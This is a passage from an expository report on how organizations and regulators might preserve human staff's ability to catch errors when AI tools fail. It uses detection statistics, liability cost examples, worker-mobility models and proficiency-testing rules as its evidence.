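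Small declines are very hard to detect. In the model's middle case, staff without practice lose about 0.37 of their squared d' in a period. By the same approximation, distinguishing that loss from chance would take roughly 3,700 faulty and 3,700 sound cases in each of the two tests. A firm could pool the results of 37 reviewers who each check 200 cases per test, but it would learn only whether they had declined on average, not which of them needed retraining.

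The employer should also test the tool, both alone and with staff using it. In the middle case, the staff's squared d' is 2.71 without the tool and 8.96 with it, so the tool adds 6.25. If the tool's squared d' when tested alone is much higher than 6.25, its evidence may overlap with what the staff already know, or they may be using it badly, for example by deferring to it when it is wrong. Repeating the tool's test on recent work can also reveal that it no longer works well.

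#### Are planted errors realistic?

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI systems that review research papers, every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had written into the papers. Raters judged that about a third of the planted contradictions didn't fit the sentences around them, a clue that people might notice too.

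Detection rates also depend on the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when a rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. An employer could therefore nearly double its staff's test scores by planting larger errors.

Airport X-ray machines insert images of prohibited items into scans of real bags. At one European airport, screeners' results on these images predicted how well they did when people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. But the airport knew which items to look for, and a test with planted errors is weak evidence of how well people catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

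### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

A firm that must pay for all the damage its errors cause may still not keep a reserve. Suppose extra training would cost an accountancy firm £50,000 a year and prevent £400,000 of damage if its AI tool failed. If the chance of failure is 10% a year, the training prevents an average of £40,000 of damage a year. If the firm pays for only 30% of the damage, its benefit from the training is £12,000 a year. Full liability would raise that benefit to £40,000, which is still £10,000 less than the training costs.

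The simulation has the same pattern. With the middle tool, an organization that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the tool first fails, and one that bears all of the harm catches 50%. But with the best tool, even an organization that bears all of the harm catches only 21.5%.

A guaranteed minimum would make the accountancy firm train anyway, at an average net cost of £10,000 a year. That may be sensible, because nobody knows the chance of a rare failure. If it were 15% instead of 10%, the training would prevent £60,000 of damage a year, more than its £50,000 cost. Errors may also be more common during a failure, for instance if one software update both breaks the tool and corrupts the accounts. But if the chance of failure were only 1%, the firm would spend £50,000 a year to prevent £4,000 of damage.

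In Gan and Gan's model, a fully liable organization using either of the two weaker tools already keeps enough skill for its staff to catch at least half of all errors during a failure, so requiring that minimum adds no cost. With the best tool, the requirement adds 0.106 per period, or 15%, to a cost of 0.701. The total of about 0.81 is still well below the 1.20 the organization would pay with the middle tool. The requirement would therefore use up less than a quarter of what an organization saved by upgrading from the middle tool to the best one.

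Average uptime is a poor guide to how large the reserve of skill should be. Two tools might each be down a fifth of the time, one in scattered single periods and the other in long stretches. When failures are long, skill is more valuable once a failure begins but less valuable while the tool works, because a working tool will probably keep working for a while. An organization that minimizes expected cost will therefore do more of its training after a long failure has started, when the first decisions have already gone wrong.

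#### Alternatives to more skilled people

Staff can catch more errors during a failure if they are allowed to raise more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors the best-tool organization catches from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra training. Among 1,000 contracts of which 20 are faulty, the higher rate would catch about six more errors and send about 150 more contracts for a second look, or roughly 25 for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile if a missed error costs £100,000 and a second look costs £50, provided that someone is skilled enough to do the second look.

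A backup tool could help even more. If the organization with the best tool kept the weakest one in reserve, its staff would catch 53% of errors with the backup, by the model's formula, which is enough to meet the 50% minimum without more training. The backup would have to come from a supplier that wouldn't fail at the same time as the main one, and it would have to catch errors the staff miss.

Different tools catch different errors, but they can all miss the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when several systems check the same paper.

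An organization may need no human reserve for decisions that can wait until its tool is working again. A company can usually put off signing a lease, for example, but a hospital can't put off an emergency scan.

### When practised staff can leave

Gan and Gan treat the organization as a single decision-maker and don't model why staff leave. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) ask which workers' skills a firm would maintain if those workers could move to a rival. In their model, the AI does the job better than the worker but sometimes fails, and the worker then takes over. Involving workers while the AI is running lowers output now but maintains their skill.

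If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and the firm needs them only to be good enough to take over. The pattern can reverse if workers can leave and every firm pays the same wage for a given level of skill. Firms then compete by offering jobs in which people learn. They most want recruits just below the AI's skill level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their later pay the most. If real firms behave this way, beginners will get the least practice in the occupations where people change jobs most easily.

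The two models also differ on what happens as AI improves. For a firm whose workers can't leave, Singh and colleagues find that practice falls when AI fails less often but doesn't change when AI merely does better work, because the firm benefits from human skill only when the AI is down. This fits an engineer who steps in during an outage. In Gan and Gan's model, people also catch errors alongside a working tool, like an auditor who reviews every set of accounts with the tool's help, so they become less useful as the tool gets more accurate.

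When workers care little about what a job teaches them, mobility can also reduce the total amount of practice, as Becker's theory would suggest. In one example with two identical firms, the first keeps its staff fully in practice and the second does not. The second later takes on workers the first has trained, and earns about 4% more per worker (7.732 against 7.465). The AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example is better evidence that free-riding can be profitable than that it will be common. A minimum that applied to both firms would stop the second from skipping practice altogether.

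### From one employer to a public standard

A regulator has to test everybody on the same errors and cases and hold them to the same target, while an employer can choose its own. The regulator also has to decide whether to test people or organizations.

The United States already tests the people who check slides of cervical cells (Pap smears) for signs of cancer. Laboratories must ensure that everyone who examines the slides takes a test at least once a year and passes, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). Anyone who scores below 90% on ten slides must take a second test, and anyone who fails that must take a 20-slide test. The regulations also provide for retraining people who fail and limiting the slides they may examine. Laboratory staff must still enrol in an approved testing programme, according to *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, a page from CMS, the agency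 that runs Medicare.

Ten slides are too few to identify weak readers reliably. If each slide counted equally, someone who reads 80% of slides correctly would have a 38% chance of passing, while someone who reads 95% correctly would have a 9% chance of failing. With 20 slides, the weaker reader's chance of passing would fall to 21%. The retests protect good readers who fail by chance, but weak readers who pass by chance never take one. A test that can end someone's career needs more cases than one an employer uses to plan training.

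Peh and colleagues describe a common way to set the pass mark, in which judges estimate, for each question, the chance that a barely competent person would get it right. The pass mark is the sum of their average estimates, so ten questions at 80% each give a pass mark of eight. For checking AI, the judges would also have to consider how much a missed error would harm people outside the firm. The examiners would have to keep the cases secret and replace them often, because a case that candidates have heard about no longer tests whether they can find the error.

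Testing individual reviewers doesn't ensure there are enough of them. One firm can plan to hire outside reviewers if its tool fails, but if 50 firms use the same tool, they will all need the same reviewers at once. A public standard therefore needs estimates of how many reviewers an occupation would need if a shared tool failed and how many new ones it is training.

Headcounts can mislead because the number of people who write reviews can grow faster than the number who judge them. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32%.

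#### Lovett's indicators for an occupation

Lovett proposes measures that could show whether an occupation is maintaining its expertise. Each has weaknesses, some of which the last column lists.

| What to track | Proposed measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current pool | Employment of beginners, and the share of people at each career stage who can work unaided | Whether the pool is large enough for a shared failure |
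| Renewal | How many beginners firms hire, and how fast they develop unaided skill | Problems that take years to appear |
| Unaided skill | Accuracy without AI, by experience and length of AI use | Other differences between heavy and light users |
| Detecting AI errors | Share of plausible but wrong outputs that people catch | False alarms, unless the test includes correct outputs |
| Skill with AI | Accuracy when using AI | Declining human skill that a better tool hides |
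| Free-riding | Each firm's junior hiring compared with its AI use, and its spending on training | Existing activities that firms relabel as training |

Lovett predicts that as AI use spreads, people's unaided skill and their ability to catch AI errors will diverge from their performance with AI. A widening gap would be the clearest warning, because results at work could keep improving while it grew. Lovett offers these measures as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated them.

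A professional body could track most of these trends by testing a random sample of members each year. This would cost much less than testing everyone, and members would have less reason to cheat if the results couldn't affect their licences. They would also have less reason to try hard, so the body might have to pay them for good scores.

A regulator that wanted to set a minimum now would have to guess how fast skill fades in law or auditing. Gan and Gan suggest measuring this by giving a new checking tool to teams in random order and testing all the teams without it at intervals. Teams still waiting for the tool would show how skill changes without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, could get extra training to see whether it replaces the practice they lose. Large audit firms already introduce new tools office by office, so randomizing the order might add little to the cost. But the study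 has to begin before every office has the tool.
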